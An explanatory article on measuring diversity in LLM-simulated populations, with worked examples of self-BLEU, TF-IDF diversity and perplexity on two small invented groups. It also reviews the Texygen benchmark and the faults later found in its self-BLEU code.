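# Measuring the diversity of generated text: self-BLEU, TF-IDF and perplexity in simulated populations

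## Simulated populations and what makes one varied

A simulated population is a set of texts or answers that language models produce while playing many different people. A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. If the text begins with a description of a person followed by a question, the continuation reads like that person's answer. Researchers call the description a persona and the simulated person an agent. An agent consists of the model, its persona and any memory of earlier events that researchers give it.

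*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a persona of a 27-year-old man of Chinese ancestry in New York. He works as a data analyst at a marketing firm in Manhattan, earns $185,000, plays basketball, leans Democratic and taps his feet when he concentrates. Li and colleagues placed such descriptions before a multiple-choice question, such as whether the person would vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and recorded the model's choice. Repeating this for a thousand personas in each US state produces results in the form of an opinion poll.

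Polling is the oldest of the three main uses. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea of a "silicon sample" to Argyle and colleagues, who showed that prompts with demographic details could reproduce aggregate patterns in US political surveys. Sceptical replies soon followed. The second use is social simulation, in which agents act on one another, for example by posting and replying on an imitation social network. Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, list opinion dynamics, cooperation and the spread of information among its topics. Companies and laboratories also use agents to test chatbots and coding assistants, because recruiting real people for every round is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat, as Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating User Simulators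 for Interactive Agents*.

### Why a crowd that answers alike is a problem

Li and colleagues simulated the 2024 presidential election with several kinds of persona. The simulated vote came closest to the real one when the personas held only census facts such as age, sex, race and state. As they let a model write more of each description, the electorate moved left, until every state voted Democratic. Some of that error is political bias, which a varied population could also have. But the unanimity also makes the result look more certain than it is. The usual margin of error for a poll of 1,000 people, about three percentage points, assumes that each respondent is drawn separately from the public. When a thousand agents agree because they all run on the same model, the thousandth answer adds almost no information to the first.

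A lack of variety is harder to notice in product tests. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) had populations of 25 agents react to an invented food-delivery app that bills $140 a week for a seven-day meal plan with fixed delivery windows. A language model extracted the complaints, and the researchers pooled those from all the populations into one list of failure types. Agents whose persona was only a name identified 15.7% of the failure types. The population optimised for variety identified 76.9%, including the limits of a shared fridge and the needs of older customers who order by landline. Yet the name-only agents scored highest for plausibility, at 4.96 out of 5. Anyone reading their replies one by one would have found little wrong with them, and a developer who relied on them would have shipped the app with what Paglieri and colleagues call "a false sense of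 robustness".

Collapse is the general name for this narrowing, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few similar ones. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, illustrate it with two agents whose personas differ on many points but who give the same neutral rating on a socially sensitive question. The later stages of training are a suspected cause. A base model is trained only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model is trained further to act as an assistant, often using human ratings of its answers. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback lowers the variety of a model's outputs. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites that result as a plausible mechanism for the narrow survey answers it reports, but warns that it does not establish the cause.

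### Wording and content

A researcher who wants a varied simulated population needs to specify how it should vary. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 269 papers with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title. In 188 of them, researchers measured diversity, using roughly 80 measures under more than 100 names. Few explained why they wanted diversity, which is odd because the reason should determine the measure.

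Text can vary in how things are said (wording diversity) or in what is said (content diversity). Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, had people write sets of five replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" Another includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". The replies in the first set differ in content, while those in the second all give the same answer in different words.

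A program that compares word sequences can barely tell the two sets apart. Such programs work with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. For example, "it was pretty dull" contains the 2-grams "it was", "was pretty" and "pretty dull". Only one 2-gram, "it was", occurs in more than one reply in the full second set, and none does in the first. By that count, both sets are about as varied as five short replies can be.

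Embeddings are commonly used to detect similarity between texts that share few or no words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model that gives similar texts similar embeddings. "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" can therefore have similar embeddings although they have no word in common. The kind of similarity that embeddings capture depends on the model. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) switched to an embedding model built for writing style, and their diversity scores no longer followed differences in meaning.

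The distinction is harder to draw in real survey answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), people and language models answered an open question about how drone operators should handle their data. The models' answers covered a median of four themes, and the human answers a median of one. Yet the models' answers resembled each other more, both in word overlap (an average of 0.125 against 0.099) and in embedding similarity (0.535 against 0.347). The theme count describes a single answer, so it doesn't show that the models' answers varied in content as a group. A population in which everyone raises the same four themes is less varied in content than one in which each person raises a different theme. The models' answers were also longer (31 words against 12), which leaves more room for both themes and shared words.

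### Variety, balance and disparity

Even when the content is settled, and each of 100 agents gives one reason for cancelling the meal plan, the crowd can be more or less diverse in several ways. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, compared uses of the word "diversity" across ecology, economics and energy policy and found that they all involved some mix of the same three properties. Variety is how many kinds there are, balance is how evenly the agents are spread across them, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another.

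| Reasons given by 100 agents | Kinds | Effective number of kinds | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 97, allergies 1, fridge space 1, delivery times 1 | 4 | 1.06 | high |
| Price 25, allergies 25, fridge space 25, delivery times 25 | 4 | 4.00 | high |
| "Too expensive" 25, "cheaper elsewhere" 25, "the price went up" 25, "poor value" 25 | 4 | 4.00 | low |

All three of these invented crowds have the same variety. The lopsided crowd differs from the other two in balance, which the third column measures with the inverse Simpson index, which Xiao and colleagues apply to multiple-choice answers. The index is one divided by the sum of the squares of each kind's share of the crowd. For the lopsided crowd the squares add up to 0.9412, which gives an index of 1.06, so the crowd has in effect little more than one reason. The other two crowds have the same index because it doesn't measure how different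 the reasons are from each other, even though a product team would learn four things from the crowd in the middle row and roughly one from the crowd in the last row.

Stirling gives the example of a community of twenty beetle species, which is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. He treats each property as necessary but not sufficient. He also notes that counting kinds, or checking how evenly they are filled, requires first judging which differences are large enough to make a new kind. For example, a researcher who files all four price complaints under "price" gets a variety of one for the last crowd in the table. Free text always requires this judgement because posts and open answers do not arrive in categories.

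### Covering the range or matching the proportions

Balance is also hard to judge because an even spread is often the wrong target. Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, ask whether the crowd at a large Sikh festival in Vancouver was religiously diverse. It was not diverse under what they call the egalitarian concept, an even spread over the world's religions, since nearly everyone was a Sikh. But it could have been diverse under the representative concept, which means resembling some wider population, because the main Sikh sects might well have been present in the same proportions as among Sikhs across North America. Judging representative diversity therefore requires naming a reference population, the real people with whom the crowd is compared.

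For simulated populations, Paglieri and colleagues similarly distinguish support coverage, which means including the whole range of possible views and habits, from density matching, which means reproducing how common each one is. An opinion poll needs density matching. If 1% of the public holds a view, one agent in a hundred should hold it, and spreading the agents evenly over all views would misrepresent public opinion. Support coverage matters more for a product test, because a small sample drawn in true proportions will often miss rare kinds of customer. For example, if 1% of the public can only order by landline, a random sample of 25 testers has about a 22% chance of including at least one of them.

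Paglieri and colleagues argue that the two aims conflict less than this suggests. They gave a personality questionnaire to 100 agents per method and compared the answers with those of 1,000 real people. Their coverage-seeking population spanned 62.9% of the human range, against 51.5% for personas built from US demographic statistics, and its proportions were also closer to the human ones. They add that a population covering the full range can be resampled to fit any proportions needed. The finding is plausible for a population that starts with little variety, because almost any widening brings it closer to real people. Further widening may not, and resampling requires knowing the true proportions, which are what a survey is meant to find out.

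There is good evidence that simulated crowds can also differ too much. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found that the models compress or exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, depending on the topic. Their answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. In the Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith and colleagues (2026) report that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between subgroups and also to portray some responses as nearly universal. Those errors shift a diversity score in opposite directions, so a population could have about the right amount of variation overall but too much between subgroups and too little in some responses.

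### Three cheap measures

Researchers often use self-BLEU, TF-IDF diversity or perplexity as quick measures of how varied a set of texts is. Self-BLEU is the average n-gram overlap of each text with the others, so a lower score means more varied wording. TF-IDF diversity represents each text as a list of word counts, with extra weight for words that few of the texts contain. It then averages the distance between all pairs of texts, so a higher score means more varied vocabulary. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the tokens of a text, so less predictable texts score higher.

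Self-BLEU measures overlap between texts, including the order of neighbouring words. TF-IDF diversity measures differences between texts, but in its usual form it compares only vocabulary, not word order. Perplexity is calculated for each text separately and does not compare agents. If a thousand agents all produce the same bizarre sentence, self-BLEU is at its maximum and TF-IDF diversity is zero, as they should be when the texts are identical. But the average perplexity is high, which could be mistaken for a sign of variety.

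Developers also commonly compute perplexity on real text to judge a model, in which case a high value is a bad sign. Tevet and Berant give the example of a dialogue model that puts all its probability on "I don't know", so its perplexity becomes infinite at the first real reply that says anything else. In a study of a simulated population, the scored text is written by the agents, and the scoring model may be different from the model that wrote it.

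The formulas for self-BLEU, TF-IDF and perplexity do not include a reference population. A simulated population with a self-BLEU of 0.4 could therefore be far more uniform than the public or far more varied. To find out which, a researcher has to compute the same score on texts that real people wrote in answer to the same question.

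## Calculating self-BLEU, TF-IDF diversity and perplexity on two small populations

Suppose that a town plans a new road and two simulated populations, of four agents each, comment on it.

| Group A | Group B |
|---|---|
| yes we need the new road | I think the road is a good idea |
| I strongly support building it | I think the road is a bad idea |
| absolutely construction should begin | I think the road is a costly idea |
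| this project gets my vote | I think the road is a vital idea |

The four replies in group A express the same opinion but have no word in common. The people in group B disagree about the road, but their replies follow one template and differ only in the adjective. So group A is diverse in wording but not in content, and group B is close to the reverse. A council looking for objections would find them only in group B.

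### Self-BLEU

BLEU is an older score for machine translation. It compares a candidate translation with one or more reference translations by counting the n-grams they share. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, applied it within a single set of texts: they scored each text with all the others as its references and averaged the results. The usual version, self-BLEU-4, counts n-grams of one to four words. With equal weight on each length, the formula that *BLEUBERI* (2025) gives for BLEU is

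BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the text's single words that also occur in a reference, p₂ is the same share for 2-grams, and so on. BLEU clips these counts to keep repetition from inflating the score. An n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the single reference that contains it most often, so the reply "road road road road" would match group B once, not four times. BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of a text that is shorter than the reference closest to it in length. If the text has c words and that reference has r, BP is exp(1 − r/c) when c ≤ r, and 1 otherwise.

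Seven of the eight words in group B's reply "I think the road is a good idea" occur in the group's other replies. So do five of its seven 2-grams (all except "a good" and "good idea"), four of its six 3-grams and three of its five 4-grams. The product 7/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 is 1/4, and its fourth root is 0.707. Every reply has eight words, so BP is 1 and the reply's score is 0.707. The other three replies have the same score, so group B's self-BLEU-4 is also 0.707.

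The four agents in Group A agree but their responses share no words, so all the group's precisions are zero and its self-BLEU-4 is 0. Lower means more varied, so this is the best possible score, while the four agents who disagree get a poor one.

The score also depends on where the differing word falls. In group B it is the seventh word of eight. Self-BLEU-4 would rise to 0.84 if the template were "in my view the new road is good", because fewer n-grams contain the adjective when it comes last. It would fall to 0.50 if the template were "the road is good for a small town", where the adjective is the fourth word. The opinions and the number of shared words are the same in all three cases.

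Zero is a common self-BLEU score in real data. Because the formula multiplies the four precisions, a text that shares no 4-gram with the others scores zero however many words it shares. For summaries of 500 news articles, *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports a self-BLEU of 0 for the human summaries, 0.001 for GPT-4's and at most 0.047 for any of the six models. Little overlap is expected because the articles were about different events, but such a narrow range makes ranking difficult.

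Smoothing is the usual fix. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) uses add-one smoothing, which in its simplest form adds one to the numerator and denominator of every precision. That would give group A a score of 0.22 and group B 0.75. The order stays the same, but group A now scores well above zero even though its replies have no overlap. Its score comes entirely from the added ones, which have more effect on short replies because those contain fewer n-grams.

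Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, looked for a standard implementation of self-BLEU but found only versions that differed greatly from paper to paper. One difference is how they compare each text with the others. *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* (2022) averages BLEU over all pairs of texts, using one reference at a time. This leaves the scores of groups A and B unchanged, but it can change those of other sets. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) defines self-BLEU as the score of a set against itself. Read literally, this definition includes each text among its own references, so every set would score 1.

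The choice of tokenizer also affects how many 4-grams the replies share, because four tokens may be fewer than four words. In *Intent Factored Generation*, Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025) split their texts with a language model's own tokenizer because some of the more random outputs contained strings that were not words and had no spaces between them.

### TF-IDF diversity

TF-IDF stands for "term frequency, inverse document frequency". It is a weighting scheme from search engines, which *CRAFT* (2026) credits to Spärck Jones in 1972. The entry for each word in a text's list is its count there (tf) multiplied by its weight (idf). In its plain form, which *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) uses, the weight is

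idf = ln(N/df)

where N is the number of texts and df is the number that contain the word. To compare two texts, a program multiplies their lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists. The result is the cosine similarity. It is 1 if the weighted words occur in the same proportions in both texts, and 0 if the texts have no weighted word in common. The distance is one minus the similarity.

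Group A scores 1, the maximum, because no two of its replies share a word. Group B's score depends on settings that none of the original papers specify.

| Weights | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts only, no idf | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Smoothed idf, every word kept | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Smoothed idf, one-letter words dropped | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Plain idf, with N and df taken from both groups together | 1.00 | 0.63 |
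| Plain idf, with N and df taken from each group alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, each of the seven template words occurs in all four replies, so its weight is ln(4/4), which is zero. Only "good", "bad", "costly" and "vital" still count, and no two replies share any of them. Plain idf has therefore removed the words that everyone uses, which are the main evidence of uniformity when measuring variety. It was designed for search, where a word that occurs in every document doesn't help to choose between them.

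By default, scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer*, part of a widely used Python library for machine learning, has a smoothed weight instead:

idf = ln((1 + N)/(1 + df)) + 1

The final "+ 1" keeps words that occur in every text from having zero weight. In group B, each template word now weighs 1 and each adjective weighs ln(5/2) + 1, or 1.916. The similarity of any two replies is 7/(7 + 1.916²) = 0.656, so the distance is 0.34. The distance rises to 0.42 with the default settings of scikit-learn's *TfidfVectorizer*, because they drop single-character tokens, here "I" and "a".

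Recent studies differ in similar ways. Sarangi and colleagues pool all of an agent's posts in their social simulations and compare raw word counts without idf, which is the formula in the first row. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) uses word pairs as well as single words, dampens high counts, and discards words that occur in too few texts. If the cut-off were two texts, that filter would remove all four adjectives from group B and leave four identical replies, at a distance of 0. The same replies in group B can therefore score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the method.

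Computing the idf weights from a separate collection of texts avoids part of this problem. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) takes its weights from a collection of scientific abstracts. It uses them in a different score, the weighted share of n-grams that are distinct, but the same step would work for TF-IDF diversity. Every population would then be scored with the same weights, and a phrase that everyone in one population repeats would keep its weight.

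Whatever the weights, a measure that compares words can't detect that the members of group A agree with each other. *CRAFT* reports that TF-IDF took 16 minutes on an ordinary processor to convert 33 million sentence pairs, against 265 minutes for embeddings on a specialised chip, but that it misses paraphrases and synonyms. In *Know Thy Reasoner*, scores from an embedding model were lower than TF-IDF scores because many answers with different wording had similar embeddings.

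Sometimes the two representations lead to different conclusions. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) compared how far a facilitator's remarks departed from the conversation just before them. Human remarks departed further than a model's when measured by embedding distance (effect size 0.644), but there was no difference by TF-IDF distance (0.002). Comparing the mix of topics gave a large difference in the opposite direction, with the model departing further (0.703). These are distances from a conversation, not between the members of a crowd, but they show how much can depend on the representation alone.

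### Why the average distance levels off

The average distance over all pairs is also widely used outside TF-IDF. It is one of three default measures in *emb-diversity* (2026), a tool that scores sets of texts from their embeddings. A short derivation, which applies to both word weights and embeddings, shows what raises this average.

Scale the list for each of N texts to length 1 and call the results v₁ to v_N. The cosine similarity of two texts is then simply the product vᵢ·vⱼ. Let v̄ be the average of all the lists. The squared length of the sum of the lists is N²|v̄|². That square contains every product vᵢ·vⱼ, including the N products of a list with itself, each of which is 1. Without those, N²|v̄|² − N remains for the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different texts. Dividing gives the mean similarity, and subtracting the mean similarity from 1 gives

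mean pairwise distance = N(1 − |v̄|²)/(N − 1)

The score depends only on the length of the texts' average vector. If the vectors all point the same way, that average has length 1 and the distance is 0. If they point in many directions, the average is shorter and the distance is larger.

Suppose the population consists of k equal groups, where everyone within a group gives the same reply and no two groups share a word. Then |v̄|² is 1/k, and in a large population the score is about 1 − 1/k. Two distinct replies score 0.50, ten score 0.90, and fifty score 0.98. Most of the increase comes from the first few distinct replies, so going from ten to fifty adds only 0.08 and can look like a minor gain.

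If the groups are unequal, |v̄|² is the sum of their squared shares. The inverse Simpson index uses this same sum, which Srivastava describes as the probability that two independent draws coincide. So 1/(1 − score) gives the effective number of kinds, which is 10 for a score of 0.90 and 50 for 0.98. The conversion is exact only for groups that share no vocabulary, but it makes differences near the top of the scale easier to see.

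The mean distance is not sensitive to rare opinions, because it depends on the square of each opinion's share, and the square of a small share is tiny. Suppose nine opinions have 11% each and a tenth has 1%. Losing the tenth and spreading its share over the rest lowers the mean distance only from 0.891 to 0.889. That change is hard to notice, but losing a rare opinion is what matters in a product test that depends on finding unusual customers.

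A diversity index based on squared shares can rise even when the number of distinct items falls. Srivastava trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on its own output for nine rounds. In samples of 13,000 words, the final model used 24% fewer distinct words than the original. But the most common words also made up a smaller share of the text, so two randomly chosen words were less likely to be the same, and the index rose.

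Counting clusters is one way to avoid the levelling-off. In *QUATRO*, Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026) measured how many different correct solutions a model could find to a mathematics problem. They grouped the solutions by text similarity, with TF-IDF cosine similarity as one option, and calculated the expected number of groups in a sample of a given size. Fifty kinds of solution then count for five times as many as ten. This method needs a threshold for when two solutions belong together, and for group A any threshold on shared words would give four "opinions".

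### Perplexity

Perplexity can't be worked out from the replies alone, because it needs a language model to score them. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities q₁ to qₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ)/n)

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the product of those probabilities is 1/64. The fourth root of that is 0.354, and the perplexity is 1/0.354, or 2.83. The model's average uncertainty per token was therefore the same as for a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens.

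One unusual word is enough to raise perplexity. Nguyen (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, contrasts a character who takes the bus to school with one who takes the yacht. The yacht makes the story livelier, but the word is much less probable, so a metric that treats low perplexity as quality would score the sentence lower. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) adds that perplexity captures mostly short-range dependencies and misses larger structure, such as whether a text is coherent.

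The perplexity of a group of texts depends on how the individual results are combined. If three replies of equal length have a perplexity of 20 and a fourth, which is gibberish, has 2,000, the mean is 515. Pooling all the tokens before applying the formula gives 63. Ahmed and colleagues average the perplexities and then take the logarithm, so a few gibberish texts can dominate their figure. Perplexity also depends on whether the model is given the survey question before the reply, since "yes" is easier to predict after a question.

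Researchers use the word for several different calculations, which disagree about whether a high value is good.

Most often, a separate model scores the generated text. Ahmed and colleagues used a Llama model to score text from Qwen, a different model family, and treated low perplexity as a sign of high quality. *SALSA-TEXT* (Gagnon-Marchand, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2018) likewise used a separate model, trained on news, to judge the quality of individual sentences. The same high perplexity could be interpreted as variety in one study and incoherence in another, and the score alone is not enough to decide which interpretation is right.

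When a model scores its own samples, the perplexity estimates how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Lee and colleagues track a related quantity, the entropy of the model's choices, as a warning of collapse during training. The entropy ended at 0.05 with one standard training method and between 0.14 and 0.23 with theirs. Self-scored perplexity comes closer to measuring diversity, but it describes the spread after a given prompt, not across prompts. If a model had one fixed reply for each of a thousand personas, and all the replies were different, its perplexity would still be 1 because it would be certain of every token.

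Srivastava measured how large that gap can be. An instruction-tuned model read 200 passages from four books and predicted the next token after each, at a tenth of the normal sampling temperature. It had in effect about 1.1 tokens to choose from for a single passage, but about 50 across all the passages together. Personas differ in the same way as passages do, so a model can have low perplexity on its own samples and still produce a varied population.

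A model's perplexity on human text measures how well the model predicts that text, not how varied the agents' replies are. In *Texygen*, Zhu and colleagues use one score for generated text under an outside model and another for real text under the generating model. A model with low perplexity on real text assigns high probability to what people write, but this does not guarantee that it will write such things when asked to play someone. Lower perplexity on human text also does not always come with more varied output. Srivastava found that further training on human text could improve a model's predictions of real text while reducing the number of distinct words in its output.

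To calculate reverse perplexity, a researcher trains a new model on the generated texts and measures its perplexity on human text. The perplexity will be high if the generated texts leave out much of what people say. Gagnon-Marchand and colleagues trained such models on 100,000 generated sentences per system and tested them on real news sentences. Two of the older systems had reverse perplexities above 8,000 and self-BLEU scores near 0.9. All six sample sentences printed for one of them begin with "A man", and most describe a man under arrest or facing charges.

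Of these scores, only reverse perplexity could penalize group A for its agreement. If the real residents are divided, a model trained only on supporters' texts should give a low probability to a reply that calls the road a bad idea. Group B's texts would at least contain that phrase. But a model trained only on group B would also do badly on real replies that don't follow the group's template, so the score mixes missing opinions with unfamiliar wording. Training a model also takes thousands of texts, so reverse perplexity is unsuitable for a survey with a few hundred short answers.

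### Shuffling, copying and adding replies

Deliberately changing the two groups shows how the measures differ more clearly than the formulas do. The first change is to shuffle the words within each group B reply separately, so that one might read "idea the good I a think road is". TF-IDF diversity stays the same because the word counts do, though a version that includes word pairs would change. Self-BLEU-4 falls, almost always to zero, because two random orders rarely share a run of four words. Perplexity under an outside model normally rises. A researcher who looked only at self-BLEU and perplexity would mistake this loss of coherence for a large increase in diversity.

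If we restore the original groups and copy every reply in group A once, the group has eight replies, each with an exact match among the others. Self-BLEU-4 therefore rises from 0 to its maximum of 1. Eight agents who all gave the same reply would also score 1, because self-BLEU no longer depends on how many different replies there are once every reply has an exact copy. TF-IDF diversity falls only from 1 to 0.857, because 4 of the 28 pairs are identical and the other 24 still have nothing in common. The average perplexity does not change.

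The pairwise version of self-BLEU averages 1/7, or 0.143, because each reply matches one of its seven partners perfectly and the other six not at all. Two papers could therefore correctly report self-BLEU scores of 1 and 0.143 for the same population, depending on which version they used.

Removing duplicates before scoring changes the result again. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) does this for each dialogue before calculating self-BLEU. Doing the same here would bring the copied group A back to 0. This makes sense for testing whether the distinct replies resemble each other, but in a simulated population it can hide the collapse the researcher is looking for. If 997 of 1,000 agents write the same sentence and three write unrelated ones, removing duplicates leaves four texts with no overlap and a self-BLEU of 0, the best possible score.

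Self-BLEU tends to rise as a set grows, if the new replies come from the same source as the old. Each new reply becomes another reference for all the others, and BLEU takes the best match among the references, so the n-gram precisions of the existing replies can rise or stay the same but never fall. The brevity penalty can slightly offset this effect if a new reply changes which reference is closest in length. A new reply that is unlike all the others will also lower the average because its own score is low.

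Suppose that every agent picks at random from the same fifty stock replies, which have no words in common. A reply scores 1 if at least one other agent picked it, and 0 otherwise. In a set of N replies, the expected self-BLEU is 1 − (49/50)^(N−1), which is 0.08 for 5 agents, 0.63 for 50 and practically 1 for 500. Self-BLEU rises even though the variety of replies the agents can produce stays the same. The mean pairwise TF-IDF distance, with fixed weights, would average 0.98 at every size.

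Published set sizes differ by more than this. Buzzard calculates self-BLEU over 5 outputs for each input. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) samples 1,000 texts and compares each with 4,999 others, and *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* uses 10,000 texts. Scores from sets this different can't be compared. Srivastava addresses this by giving every text ten references, however many are available. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026), which studies simulated shopping queries, uses matching search intents for every prompt style, so a difference in the score can't come from one set covering more topics.

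Measures that pool all the texts also depend on the number of texts. The share of distinct n-grams, for example, shrinks as the pool grows. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) had 50 model answers per question but only about three human ones, so the models would have looked repetitive because of the sample count alone. The study therefore averages the overlap between pairs of answers.

Averaging over pairs does not fully remove the effect of group size on TF-IDF diversity, because idf weights calculated from the group itself change with its size. If 100 agents fill group B's template, each with a different adjective, the weight of an adjective under the smoothed formula rises from 1.9 to 4.9. The distance between two replies rises from 0.34 to 0.78, even though any two replies still share seven of their eight words. Fixed weights would have left the distance at 0.34, so the populations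 being compared need either the same size or the same weights.

The two populations also need to have the same amount of text, because sample length affects the measured difference. When Srivastava compared the original GPT-2 with the one trained on its own output, the retrained model used 24% fewer distinct words in samples of 13,000 words and 43% fewer in longer samples.

| Measure | Responds to | Misses |
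|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | Shared phrases and exact copies | Agreement in different words; how many copies there are, once every text has one; nonsense, which can improve the score |
| TF-IDF diversity | Shared vocabulary, and how evenly replies divide into groups with different vocabularies | Agreement in different words; word order; rare opinions; differences between populations that already have many kinds of reply |
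| Perplexity of generated text under an outside model | Unusual or incoherent wording | Any similarity between agents, including exact copies |
| Perplexity of a model on its own samples | How freely the model chooses its next token after a given prompt | Differences between the replies to different personas |
| Perplexity of a model on human text | Real wording to which the model gives little probability | What the agents actually wrote |
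| Reverse perplexity | Real wording that is missing from the generated texts | Whether a high value comes from missing opinions or from unfamiliar wording |

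## The Texygen benchmark and the first faults found in self-BLEU

Self-BLEU dates from 2018, when many researchers were trying to generate text with generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains two models against each other, a generator that writes sentences and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. The generator learns from whether the discriminator mistakes its sentences for real ones. Researchers hoped this would fix a weakness of ordinary language models, which learn by predicting the next word of real sentences but, when generating text, have to continue from their own words, including any mistakes.

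GANs had worked well for images, but they tended to collapse. Once a generator produces a few convincing sentences, it can keep repeating them without reflecting the rest of its training data. Zhu and colleagues describe the result as "a single sample or a small family of very similar samples".

The usual quality score rewarded repetition. Researchers computed BLEU for each generated sentence, using a whole collection of real sentences as references, and averaged the results. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (Budhkar, Vishnubhotla and colleagues, 2019) points out that a generator that printed one real sentence a thousand times would score 100%. Self-BLEU compares the generated sentences with each other instead, so the same generator would get the worst possible score.

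### Six generators of image captions

Zhu and colleagues introduced self-BLEU as part of Texygen, a software package for training and scoring text generators under the same conditions. They took 20,000 captions from COCO, a collection of photographs with short descriptions, and used half for training and half for testing. Texygen included seven models, but one produced no meaningful sentences, which left five GANs and a plain language model.

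| Model | BLEU-4 against test captions (higher = closer to real text) | Self-BLEU-4 (lower = more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| LeakGAN | 0.355 | 0.848 |
| Plain language model | 0.305 | 0.583 |
| SeqGAN | 0.294 | 0.670 |
| TextGAN | 0.277 | 0.804 |
| RankGAN | 0.264 | 0.762 |
| MaliGAN | 0.257 | 0.606 |

LeakGAN scored highest on BLEU because its captions matched the real ones best, but they also matched each other far more than the plain model's did. The plain model, which the GANs were meant to improve on, had the lowest self-BLEU-4 and beat the other four GANs on test BLEU-4.

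The differences between models are larger with longer n-grams. With 2-grams, all six models have a self-BLEU between 0.916 and 0.966, because almost any pair of neighbouring words in a caption turns up in some other caption. With 5-grams, the range is 0.408 to 0.780.

Zhu and colleagues also write that all the models were less diverse than the training data. Their table gives no score for that data, so a reader can't tell how far the plain model's 0.583 is above the score for the real captions. In *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models*, Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2019) trained four of the Texygen models on larger datasets and scored the real training text in the same way.

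| Self-BLEU-4 | Captions | News | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 0.489 | 0.261 | 0.405 |
| Plain language model | 0.425 | 0.196 | 0.342 |
| MaliGAN | 0.451 | 0.328 | 0.480 |
| RankGAN | 0.583 | 0.371 | 0.527 |
| SeqGAN | 0.700 | 0.507 | 0.552 |

Here the plain model's text is more varied than real text on all three datasets, and MaliGAN's is too on captions. Zhu and colleagues reported the opposite, although their training sets were different. A small model from 2018 is also unlikely to have written more varied captions than people did. The plain model's captions had a BLEU-4 of 0.507 against the test captions, while real training captions scored 0.622, so its sentences contained more word sequences that people don't write. A garbled sentence matches neither the real captions nor the other generated ones, so some of the plain model's apparent variety was probably error.

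### A fault in the code

Researchers working with Texygen reported in 2020 that its self-BLEU code contained an error. The first evaluation was correct, but every later one scored sentences from one set against references from another, so the score no longer measured how much the sentences in a single set resembled each other.

For example, a generator might collapse onto one sentence early in training and onto a completely different one later. If the references come from the earlier stage, it would score close to 0 in the later evaluation, as if it were extremely varied. A stable and varied generator would score higher, and so appear less varied.

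The simple fix was to take the sentences and the references from the same set. But this gave every model a score of 1, because each sentence was among its own references and matched itself perfectly. Even the four supporters of the road in group A, who share no words, would score 1.

A correct program therefore leaves each text out of its own references. It must identify the text by its position in the list, because matching on wording would also remove identical texts from other agents.

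Using two sets to compute self-BLEU can be valid. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, deliberately drew two samples from the same model and scored one against the other. This prevents any sentence from being its own reference, and a collapsed model still scores high because both samples contain the same few sentences.

It is unclear how much the fault affected published results. Montahaei and colleagues, who wrote their own BLEU program, found RankGAN's output more varied than SeqGAN's on captions, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found the reverse. But the two studies also used different training data, which could explain the disagreement. Budhkar and colleagues add that the Texygen paper doesn't make clear how many sentences went into each score, and that number alone can change self-BLEU a great deal. They scored each of 1,000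 sentences against the other 999.

### Random words score perfectly

Even when computed correctly, self-BLEU gives incoherent text a better diversity score, as shuffling the words of group B's replies showed. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues note in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) that a model generating random words gets a perfect self-BLEU score.

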